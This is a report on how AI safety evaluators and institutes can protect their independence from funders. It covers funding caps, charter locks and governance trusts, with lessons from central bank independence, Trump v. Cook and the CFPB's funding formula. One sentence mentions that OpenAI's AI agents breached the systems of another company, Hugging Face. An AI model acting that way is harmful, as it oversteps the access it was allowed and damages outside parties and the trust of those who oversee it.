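# How AI safety organizations can bind themselves to stay independent of their funders

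## How funders gain influence and what a precommitment is

Organizations that study or check the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) need money, and much of it comes from AI companies, people who got rich from those companies, and governments, all of which have an interest in what the organizations find. In this report, "funder" means any of these, or anyone else whose money, computing credits or paid contracts an organization relies on. Some organizations try to protect their judgment with precommitments, which are rules adopted before any pressure arrives that make a tempting later choice impossible or penalize it. The idea comes from bargaining theory and is much older than the AI industry.

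An institute might be about to publish a finding that its largest funder dislikes. The director believes the finding, but she also knows that the funder's grant pays dozens of colleagues who had no part in the research.

Something close to this happened in 2017 at New America, a think tank in Washington. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given it $21 million over the years. In June, New America's Open Markets team, led by Barry Lynn, posted a 150-word statement applauding the European Union for fining Google $2.7 billion. A couple of days later, the think tank's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn that his team had to leave. Her reasons are in dispute. Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) reports that one of Lynn's colleagues described an ultimatum from Schmidt, while Slaughter blamed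 Lynn's conduct toward colleagues and a Google spokesperson denied any threat. An exchange a year earlier about a conference on monopolies, described by The Intercept (2017), is more telling. Slaughter told Lynn to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others" and mentioned that she was trying to expand the relationship with Google. The plainest reading is that she saw that criticism might cost New America funding without anyone at Google having to tell her.

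### Six channels of influence

The most familiar way funders gain influence is through the threat, stated or only suspected, of withdrawing their money. How often this happens is hard to measure because people who gave in have little reason to talk about it. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, asked researchers from 208 published health trials whether a funder had tried to delay, alter or discredit their work. Half replied, and 18 percent of those who answered the questions reported at least one attempt. Most of the reports concerned government funders and none concerned industry or charities, so companies are not the only funders to worry about. But the numbers are too small to rank funders by how much they interfere, and a survey of published trials misses any trial that a funder kept from being published.

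A funder can also get favorable findings without pressuring anyone, by choosing whom to fund. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the outside reviews of their work. Both are frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models. Even if every reviewer they pick is honest, the companies still decide which ones to hire again.

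A funder can influence research by choosing which questions are studied, without changing the answers. Suppose a company pays for tests of whether its model could help someone build a weapon, but not for tests of how the model sorts job applicants. It will get truthful reports about the weapon and none about the applicants. Evaluators are outside organizations that test AI companies' models or safety practices. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that frontier AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. They attribute this power to the companies' control over the data, logs and models that a serious test requires.

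Companies can influence researchers without paying them, by controlling access to their systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reports that terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks being banned from the platform or sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes tech research as unusual among sciences of global scale because the industry that regulators might restrain generates and controls the data and also pays for much of the research.

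Job offers can influence individual staff. An analyst who hopes to work at the company next year has a reason to go easy on it this year, and this won't appear in the institute's accounts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces staff who moved between AI companies, charities and evaluators. For instance, the chief executive of Guidelight formerly advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Career histories like these are evidence of close ties, but not that anyone softened a finding.

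Shared wealth is the hardest channel of influence to see because it works without anyone having to act. The funder's fortune rises with the company under study. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, after OpenAI's AI agents had breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. A damning report could hurt the listings on which the next round of grants depends. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar tie between the United Nations' AI panel and donors who had financed the companies that the panel assessed.

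Bak-Coleman expects defenders to point out that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. He replies that independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would think after learning of the connection, a test he takes from the conflict-of-interest policy of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. That test seems right for an organization whose value depends entirely on being trusted, and a narrower rule can miss a lot. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which covers the evaluator's own shares but not its donors'.

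### Binding oneself

A threat works only on someone who can give in. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining around this point. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

His example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. He signs an enforceable bet with a third person under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now leave him worse off than walking away. At $17,000, for example, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, a net loss of $2,000. At $16,000 he comes out $4,000 ahead. The seller can work this out too, and so must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has improved his position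 by making some of his own options worse.

An institute can protect itself from pressure by taking away its director's power to pull a report. A director who has that power will face requests to use it. Once it is gone, the director can truthfully say so, and a funder who knows this gains little by asking. Schelling gives an example from Yale, where instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it. By taking away that freedom, the rule protected them from students who wanted their grades changed.

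Schelling also explains how commitments fail. The seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and the third person has good reason to accept because he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling concludes that most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to somebody else, in the hope that this person is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. A determined funder will therefore next approach whoever can waive an institute's rule. Commitments also fail when they are secret, since a rule can't deter a funder who has never heard of it. Vague wording allows what Schelling calls casuistry, which is reinterpreting the promise so that it appears to have always allowed the concession.

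The house buyer binds himself to gain an advantage over an opponent, but people also bind themselves because they distrust themselves. Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and refuse any later order to let him go. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) separates strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. An institute with a powerful funder needs the first to discourage the funder from making demands, and the second because it does not fully trust itself to refuse them. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* lists ways people precommit, which include removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying access to it, and arranging not to know about it. An institute could use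 the last of these by keeping its researchers from learning who paid for their project.

Elster later came to doubt that this picture fits politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he discusses the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster calls this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

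The same doubt applies to organizations. Founders who write a strict charter choose its purpose themselves, but many will have left by the time it restricts anyone. It then restrains their successors, who never agreed to it and may sincerely think it mistaken. A charter therefore has to hold against clever people who want to be rid of it. The philosopher Spinoza, whom Elster quotes at the start of his chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound*, wrote that a king's ministers obey his permanent decrees by refusing any command that contravenes them, much as Ulysses's crew obeyed him by leaving him tied. A charter likewise needs people who will refuse the current leader's orders when they violate it.

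Without such people a promise is weak. In *Of Civill Lawes*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not subject to them, because "he that can bind, can release," and so anyone bound only to himself is not bound. Economists found the same problem in governments that promise low inflation and later have reason to break their word. An institute's board has this problem whenever it posts a policy that it can delete by majority vote. The policy still has some force, because the board has staked its reputation on it and would be embarrassed to break it in public, but that force depends on how closely outsiders are watching.

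### Four designs and four tests

Organizations that want more than a published promise have mostly used four designs, alone or together. A funding cap limits the share of income that may come from one source. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, considers caps of 10 and 15 percent but concedes that auditors may struggle to stay below them because there are so few frontier AI companies to audit. A refusal policy is a published rule against taking any money from certain sources. A charter lock is a provision in the founding documents that the current leaders cannot change on their own. A governance trust is a body of trustees that holds voting or appointment rights for a stated purpose rather than for profit.

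The designs build on ordinary legal forms. A nonprofit may earn money but has no owners to pay profits to. In a trust, trustees hold property or rights that they must use for other people or for a set purpose. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

Caps and refusal policies weaken a funder's threat to withdraw. A cap does this by limiting how much the organization would lose if any one funder left, though how low the cap must be depends on the budget. Charter locks and governance trusts make it harder for the organization's later leaders to change its purpose. None of the four does much about job offers or about a company's control over access to its models. A refusal policy that names only AI companies also still allows donations from people who got rich on those companies' shares.

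Four questions show how much any of these rules is worth:

- Who can undo the rule? If the people who would feel the pressure can repeal it, Hobbes's objection applies. If somebody else holds that power, it matters who appoints and pays them.
- What does undoing it cost? The house buyer's forfeit was $5,000. For an institute the price may be a court case, a long wait or public embarrassment.
- Who can enforce it? Schelling observes that a company's "right" to be sued is really its power to make promises, since it lets others do business with the company safely. A rule that no outsider can take to court rests on the goodwill of insiders.
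- Can the body live without the money? A precommitment can make a threat pointless. It cannot keep a funder who would simply rather spend the money elsewhere, and an institute that closes its doors has kept its independence to no purpose.

Readers can usually answer the questions about repeal, cost and enforcement from an organization's documents. These documents describe its legal independence, which is the freedom its rules give it. Its actual independence is how freely it acts, which also depends on how much money it has and on its leaders' courage.

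The main drawback of a binding rule is that it still applies after circumstances change. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a constitutional framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over the living. Evaluators can face the same problem. Suppose an evaluator has five equal payers and caps each at a fifth of its income, and then two of them merge. The evaluator now breaks its own rule, though nobody tried to influence it, and must turn money away or find new payers quickly. A policy of refusing certain funding, adopted when testing a model was cheap, may leave an evaluator too small to test anything properly once testing becomes expensive.

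Exceptions would make the rule more flexible, but Schelling warns that any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment, and a funder will read the exceptions closely. Delay, one of the devices Elster lists, is probably the best compromise. If the board can change the rule but the change takes effect only after a year, the organization can still adapt, and a funder who wants to stop a report this month gains nothing by pressing for the change. This works only if the organization has enough reserves to last the year.

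## Central banks: legal independence and how it fared under political attack

A central bank issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rate. Governments care about that rate because cheap credit pleases voters before an election and lowers the cost of government debt. Yet over the past half-century, most governments have passed laws that prevent them from controlling it. Economists have studied this precommitment more closely than any other, using data from more than a hundred countries. Since 2019, the presidents of Turkey and the United States have openly attacked it.

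### The temptation that independence removes

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government announces that it will not build dams to protect a flood plain. If people believe it, they build their houses elsewhere. But if houses do go up on the plain, the government will want to protect them, and people who foresee this will build there. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the policy that was best when the government announced it is no longer best once people have acted.

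Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, so they have to guess how fast prices will rise. If prices rise faster than they guessed, labor turns out to be cheap, firms hire more people, and output rises for a while. A government that has promised stable prices therefore gains by breaking its promise after workers have signed their contracts. In a simple version of the model, the government tries to make this loss as small as possible:

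π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they set wages. One point of surprise inflation raises output by b percent. The government wants output to be k percent above its normal level, and λ is the weight it gives this goal relative to stable prices.

By the time the government acts, πᵉ is already fixed. Differentiating with respect to π and setting the result to zero gives π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0. But the public can do this calculation too, and it will not expect less inflation than the government is going to choose. Setting π = πᵉ removes the surprise and leaves

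π = λbk

The government gets inflation of λbk and no extra output. With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 2, inflation is 1 percent.

Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation falls to 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 percent. The table gives the loss in each case, measured with the government's λ of 0.5.

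| What happens | Inflation | Extra output | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero inflation and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0.67% | 0.67% | 1.33 |
| People expect the government to break it | 1% | 0% | 3.00 |
| A stricter banker with λ = 0.1 decides | 0.2% | 0% | 2.04 |

The government does best by breaking a promise that people believe, so people won't believe it. This leaves the government with a score of 3.00, where lower is better. Giving up control lowers the score to 2.04, almost as good as a promise it could keep.

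Rogoff pointed out that a stricter banker does less to protect output from shocks. Suppose a jump in oil prices would cut output by 3 percent. A banker with λ = 0.5 lets inflation run 1 point higher than people expected, which limits the fall in output to 2 percent. A banker with λ = 0.1 allows only about 0.3 points, and output falls by 2.7 percent. Rogoff concluded that a government should pick someone stricter than itself, but not someone who cares only about inflation. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) suggested a different compromise, in which the government can overrule the banker but faces a fixed penalty for doing so. New Zealand's central bank law of 1989 came close to this by letting ministers override the bank's inflation goal only through a public order that lapsed after a year at most.

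Two objections to the theory matter for any institution that wants to bind itself. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US central bank, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he and his colleagues had never tried to push output above its normal level. In the formula this means k = 0, which leaves no bias to cure. That may be true of Blinder's colleagues, but unlike the politicians who might have replaced them, they did not have to win elections. Bennett McCallum's objection, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), is harder to answer. He argued that appointing a strict banker only relocates the temptation, since a government that can dismiss the banker has the same reason to do so as it had to break its promise. Schelling had noticed the same problem with contracts in general. The value of appointing a strict banker therefore depends on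 how hard the banker is to dismiss.

### What the legal provisions block

Central bank laws usually combine several provisions, each aimed at a different way of getting at the people who set interest rates.

| Provision | What it blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms | Replacing the whole board after one election | Filling the seats of members who resign early |
| For-cause protection, under which an official can lose the job only for stated misconduct or neglect | Firing a member over a vote | Finding some misconduct to use as a pretext |
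| Own income | Cutting the budget to punish a decision | Changing the law that grants the income |
| Ban on lending to the government | Ordering the bank to print money for the state's bills | Pressing it to buy government bonds from investors instead |
| Published inflation target | Letting inflation drift up unnoticed | Raising the target, or blaming a miss on events |

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), shows how the first three fit together. Its Board of Governors has seven members with 14-year terms, and one term ends every second year, so a president can normally fill two seats in four years. The president can remove a governor before the term ends only for cause. The Fed pays its own costs from the interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress can't use an annual budget vote to threaten it. When the Fed began to lose money in 2022, it kept paying its staff and recorded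 the shortfall to be made up from later profits.

The European Central Bank has the strongest legal protection. The European Union's treaties guarantee its independence and forbid it to lend to governments. Changing those articles requires the consent of every member state, so no single government can do what McCallum feared.

### Evidence that independence lowers inflation

The best-known test, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), scored the central banks of 16 rich countries on legal independence and compared the scores with the countries' economic records from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation, while Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, as the formula predicts,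 since the inflation a government adds doesn't improve either one.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, and officials in those countries mostly followed the law. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti coded the laws of 72 countries on 16 points, such as who appoints the governor, who settles a conflict over policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. Stronger laws went with lower inflation among the industrial countries, but the laws did not explain inflation among the developing countries. The turnover of governors was a better guide there, with higher inflation where governors changed more often than governments normally do, regardless of the law. Argentina went through nearly one governor a year.

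This is the clearest evidence for distinguishing legal from actual independence. But turnover is an imperfect measure of actual independence, because a governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades.

Adam Posen doubted that the law does much even in rich countries. In *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993), he argued that independence and low inflation both come from a financial sector that dislikes inflation and is strong enough to defend the bank. Germany had such a financial sector, as well as a public that remembered the currency collapse of 1923. When Posen controlled for a measure of the financial sector's opposition to inflation, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

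The Fed's history gives him some support. The law governing it changed little between the chairmanships of Arthur Burns in the 1970s and Paul Volcker after 1979. Yet inflation reached almost 15 percent in early 1980 and then fell below 4 percent by the end of 1982 under Volcker, who was prepared to cause a deep recession. But failing to find an effect in a few dozen countries is weak evidence that none exists. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010) and found that journals had favored significant results, but that a real effect remained after they corrected for this.

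Sudden changes in the law are better evidence, because a country's financial sector and history stay the same from one week to the next. In May 1997, Britain's government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates with almost no warning. Mark Spiegel (1998) compared ordinary British government bonds with inflation-linked ones around the announcement and found that the long-run inflation investors expected fell by roughly half a percentage point. Investors evidently learned something from the change, if only about the government's intentions.

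Davide Romelli's *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (2024) covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and finds that reforms strengthening legal independence paused after the 2008 financial crisis and resumed around 2016. Politicians were pressuring central banks over roughly the same years. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) uses analysts' country reports from 2010 on to track this pressure at 118 central banks, and finds that it was almost always for lower interest rates. Strong laws did not prevent it, and higher inflation tended to follow.

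Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to count their personal contacts with Fed officials. Richard Nixon, who wanted easy money before the 1972 election but never fired anyone at the Fed, had about 160 contacts, and Bill Clinton had 6. Many contacts are innocent, since presidents also call the Fed in a crisis, so Drechsel used the well-documented Nixon episode to separate pressure from ordinary consultation. He estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's permanently raises American prices by more than 8 percent, with no lasting effect on output. Much of the estimate rests on a single president, so its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

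### Turkey

In 2001, after a financial crisis, Turkey adopted a modern central bank law that made stable prices the bank's main goal, banned lending to the treasury and gave the governor a five-year term. In July 2018, decrees that accompanied the move to an executive presidency removed the five-year term from the law and gave the president the power to appoint the governor. Most of the other provisions stayed in force.

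President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has long argued that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists think they reduce it. In July 2019 he dismissed the governor of Turkey's central bank, Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main rate at 24 percent, and complained that Çetinkaya had not done as he was told. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the rate to 8.25 percent within a year, and Erdoğan replaced him in November 2020 as the lira fell. Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal, raised the rate to 19 percent. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase and less than five months after he took the job. When markets reopened, the lira fell by as much as 15 percent.

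Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate from 19 to 14 percent between September and December 2021 while inflation was rising. Annual inflation was 16 percent in the month of Ağbal's dismissal and reached 85 percent in October 2022. Imported prices, including the energy prices that jumped everywhere after Russia invaded Ukraine, explain only a small part of the Turkish figure, since inflation in the euro area peaked at under 11 percent in the same month. After his re-election in 2023, Erdoğan let new officials raise the rate from 8.5 to 50 percent.

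Turkey kept the ban on lending to the treasury and the goal of stable prices, but neither helped once the president could replace the governor overnight. The case doesn't neatly fit Barro and Gordon's model, in which the government knows that the extra inflation is harmful but cannot resist it, because Erdoğan seems to have believed that he was right. For-cause protection would have guarded against both temptation and mistaken belief, because it doesn't depend on why the president wants someone gone.

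### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

American governors do have that protection, and President Donald Trump has tested it. On August 20, 2025, the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs to 2038, of mortgage fraud committed before she joined the Fed. Within a two-week span, she had signed papers naming homes in two cities as her main residence. Trump demanded her resignation the same day and announced on August 25 that he was firing her. She denied wrongdoing and sued. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years.

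Trump also put pressure on Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair. According to Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in late 2025 into whether Powell had lied to Congress about the renovation of a Fed building. The department dropped it in April 2026, reportedly because a Republican senator on the banking committee refused to advance Trump's nominee for the next chair, Kevin Warsh, until it did. The rules on removing Fed officials did not protect Powell from prosecutors, but a senator whose vote the president needed seems to have done so.

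Lower courts kept Cook in office, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion begins with the Revolutionary War, when printing money made the currency almost worthless. He writes that Congress saw it would have "to tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to somebody else. The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause for removal. Roberts replied that this would turn for-cause protection into employment at will, and he made three rulings that any institution with a similar clause could learn from.

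Courts may review the president's reasons for removing a governor. Cause must meet a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The test is whether the official is unfit or the president just wants a more agreeable replacement. Otherwise a president could use any mistake as a pretext, and governors would know that when they voted. A governor must also have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before removal. Cook had neither, which was enough to decide the case.

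The third ruling protects less than it may seem to. Roberts did not require a trial or a meeting with the president, and an exchange of letters may be enough. The court also did not decide whether Cook's conduct amounted to cause. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the court rejected both Trump's loose definition and Cook's strict one and gave none of its own. The ruling that a judge may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit was perhaps more important in practice. If Cook had been entitled only to back pay, the president could have controlled her seat for years and owed only her salary.

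The same day, the court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had also fired. Commissioners had for-cause protection too, which the court had upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. The justices overruled that case and held that the president must be able to remove such officials at will, but they mentioned the Fed as a possible exception, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* notes. The Fed's protection survived even though its law says only "for cause," while the trade commission's law spelled out the grounds for removal (inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office).

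Roberts justified the difference by the Fed's descent from the early national banks, which ran their affairs at a distance from the president. Many readers found this weak. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called it an "ad hoc historical exemption," as quoted in Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. Brookings thinks the real reason was a policy judgment that a politically run Fed would do too much damage, but it expects the five-vote majority to last. If Brookings is right, the Fed kept its protection because enough powerful people think the economy needs it, which is close to what Posen argued about independence laws in general.

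In a footnote, Roberts warned that the ruling might not cover new regulatory powers far removed from monetary policy. Congress can also still repeal for-cause protection by ordinary legislation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, thought any change should come that way.

Within weeks, the White House tried again to remove Cook. Mena and English's *White House renews its attempt to remove Fed Governor Lisa Cook* describes a letter of August 5 that repeated the accusation of mortgage fraud and gave her 21 days to reply. Her lawyers answered that she had made an "inadvertent error," according to the Washington Examiner's *Fed governor Lisa Cook defends herself against mortgage fraud allegations*. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports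 that in October Trump set up a committee to question her at the White House. Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his pick for labor secretary and an official he appointed to lead another agency.

Cook has refused to attend the White House hearing. Her lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision," according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Officials had warned her in a November 3 letter that they might hold her absence against her. The hearing was rescheduled for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). In early December 2026 Cook was still a governor, no prosecutor had charged her with a crime, and a second dismissal followed by a second lawsuit looked likely.

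Interest rates have not gone the way Trump wanted. Warsh became chair in late May 2026, and Trump said he would not have chosen him without expecting lower rates. In June the Fed's rate-setting committee, which includes the governors and five regional bank presidents, voted 12 to 0 against the cut Trump had demanded. Kuttner (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady*, took the vote as a sign of Warsh's independence. In September the committee raised rates, and Trump called Warsh's colleagues "hostile" and "partisan." At the end of October, six days before the midterm elections, the committee left rates between 3.75 and 4 percent. Cook and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland bank, voted for another increase. According to Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, this was the first time in 34 years that a governor and a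 regional president had dissented together.

The Fed's staggered seats gave it some protection. Powell's term as chair ended in May, but his term as a governor runs until 2028. He stayed on, which denied Trump a vacancy, and Trump has called on him to leave. Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board?*, expected a power struggle between the old chair and the new one because the board has few written rules for governing itself.

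Yet the law may not deserve all the credit. Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026) attributes the new chair's hard line to persistent inflation and to investors' doubts about his independence. Bond investors who fear inflation demand higher interest, so giving in to the president might have raised the government's long-term borrowing costs. Warsh could have been resisting Trump, responding to markets, or both. Cook's vote is easier to interpret, because she asked for a rate increase eight days before the date first set for her hearing.

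### Where the comparison with a nonprofit breaks down

A research institute or an evaluator can copy some of these provisions. It can stagger its board members' terms so that a funder's allies cannot all join at once. It can require a stated cause, written notice and a chance to reply before anyone removes the head of research. It can also announce in advance what it will publish and when. Cook's case suggests that someone outside the organization should judge whether the cause is real, and that the head of research should keep the job until that person has decided.

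But a central bank's protection rests on a statute. The president cannot amend the Federal Reserve Act, and Cook could ask a judge to enforce it against him. A nonprofit's protections usually sit in its bylaws, which its own board can often rewrite, or in an employment contract. A research director fired in breach of her contract can sue, but American courts generally award money and rarely give the job back. A funder who wants her gone can offer to cover the damages. A charter lock gives the institute more protection, but still far less than a statute gives a central bank.

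A government that pressures its central bank also has more to lose than a company that drops a troublesome evaluator. The lira fell as soon as markets reopened after Ağbal's dismissal, and such a government can expect to pay more interest on its debt. The company faces at worst some bad publicity, and only if journalists notice.

The largest difference between the Fed and a nonprofit is income. The Fed creates the money with which it buys bonds, and covers its expenses from the interest. This is rare even among public bodies. To shield the consumer finance bureau from congressional budget votes, Congress gave it a claim on the Fed's earnings. A nonprofit's nearest equivalent is an endowment. If it can safely spend 4 percent of its capital a year, an institute with a budget of $10 million needs an endowment of $250 million, which somebody has to donate first. Cook's salary does not depend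 on the president's goodwill, but a research director at an institute without an endowment loses her job when a funder ends the grant that pays for it, even if she can be dismissed only for cause.

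## The US consumer finance bureau: a budget set by formula

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces rules for American mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and debt collection. Congress created it in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis, and had the Federal Reserve fund it so that its budget wouldn't need a yearly vote. The bureau's director requests money from the Fed, which has to pay, up to a ceiling set by a formula. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in May 2024, but in February 2025 a new acting director decided not to request money.

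### Why Congress gave up its yearly vote

An agency funded by yearly appropriations has to keep the committees that write them happy, because they can cut its budget or forbid it to spend money on a particular rule. In its report on the 2010 bill, the Senate banking committee gave the example of the office that had supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies the government had to take over in 2008. The committee thought that members of Congress had used the office's yearly appropriations to put pressure on it.

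The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) notes that several other financial regulators are also funded outside the yearly appropriations process, but mostly by fees from the firms they supervise. Congress had also funded the oversight of auditors through a levy on companies. Funding the bureau from the Fed instead keeps it from depending on the lenders it regulates. Because the Fed normally hands its profits to the Treasury, the arrangement costs taxpayers the same as an appropriation would.

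The law requires the Fed to transfer whatever the director finds "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, up to a ceiling. Congress set the ceiling at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, after lower percentages in the first two years. Those expenses were $4.98 billion, so the ceiling for fiscal year 2013 was $597.6 million. Since then it has risen each year with an index of pay and benefits for state and local government workers. The index had grown by about 38 percent by 2025, which raised the ceiling to $823 million. Cutting the Fed's current spending would not lower the ceiling, because it is based on the Fed's 2009 expenses.

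Other provisions protect the money once the bureau has it. The appropriations committees may not review the transfers, and the bureau keeps what it doesn't spend. The White House budget office normally releases agencies' money in installments, but it can't do this with the bureau's money. However, the bureau receives money only when its director requests it.

### Two Supreme Court cases

The 2010 law gave the director a five-year term and allowed the president to dismiss the director only for cause. In June 2020, the Supreme Court struck down that restriction 5–4 in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, holding that the president must be able to dismiss an agency's sole director at will. The ruling did not change the funding formula. President Joe Biden used the new power in January 2021, when he asked Trump's appointee, Kathleen Kraninger, to resign and she did.

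Two trade groups for payday lenders sued over a rule the bureau had issued in 2017, arguing that the bureau's funding formula violated the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which lets money leave the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it by law. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two on May 16, 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas, quoted in Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds financial agency's novel funding structure* (2024), wrote that an appropriation is "simply a law that authorizes expenditures" from a particular public source for designated purposes. Dodd-Frank specifies both the source and the purposes, so Congress doesn't have to vote on the sum every year.

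The court settled only whether the Fed may fund the bureau, though the bureau's supporters took the ruling as proof that its funding was safe. The director still decided whether to request the money, and since 2020 the president had been able to replace the director at will.

### A director who asked for nothing

The bureau had a warning in January 2018, when acting director Mick Mulvaney requested no money for the next quarter and spent its reserves instead. Trump had put Mulvaney, his own budget director, in charge after the bureau's first director resigned in late 2017. Mulvaney later requested money again, and the bureau suffered little damage. The rule that a director could be removed only for cause was still in force, but it made no difference because the first director had left voluntarily.

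In February 2025 Trump fired Rohit Chopra, the director Biden had appointed, and then chose Russell Vought, his budget director, as acting director. The provision that kept the White House budget office away from the bureau's money no longer protected the bureau, because the head of that office now ran it.

On February 8, Vought wrote to the Fed that he would request no more money that year. Chopra had already drawn $494 million for the first half of the fiscal year. Vought justified his decision by calling the bureau's reserves, which it had built up for lean times, "in fact, excessive." He also tried to cut the staff, which had numbered 1,758 in 2024, to 207.

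A few months later, Congress reduced the ceiling after considering several versions of the change. It used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority.

| Version | Share of the Fed's 2009 expenses | Ceiling for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | 12%, raised with pay since 2013 | $823 million |
| House bill, May 2025 | 5%, with no credit for past pay growth | $249 million |
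| First Senate draft, June 2025 | 0% | $0 |
| Law signed on July 4, 2025 | 6.5%, raised with pay since 2013 | $446 million |

The Senate dropped the zero ceiling because its parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that it broke the rule reserving such bills for budget matters. The final bill, which still cut the bureau's ceiling, passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. An amendment to keep the old ceiling failed, as it needed three-fifths of the Senate to overcome a budget objection.

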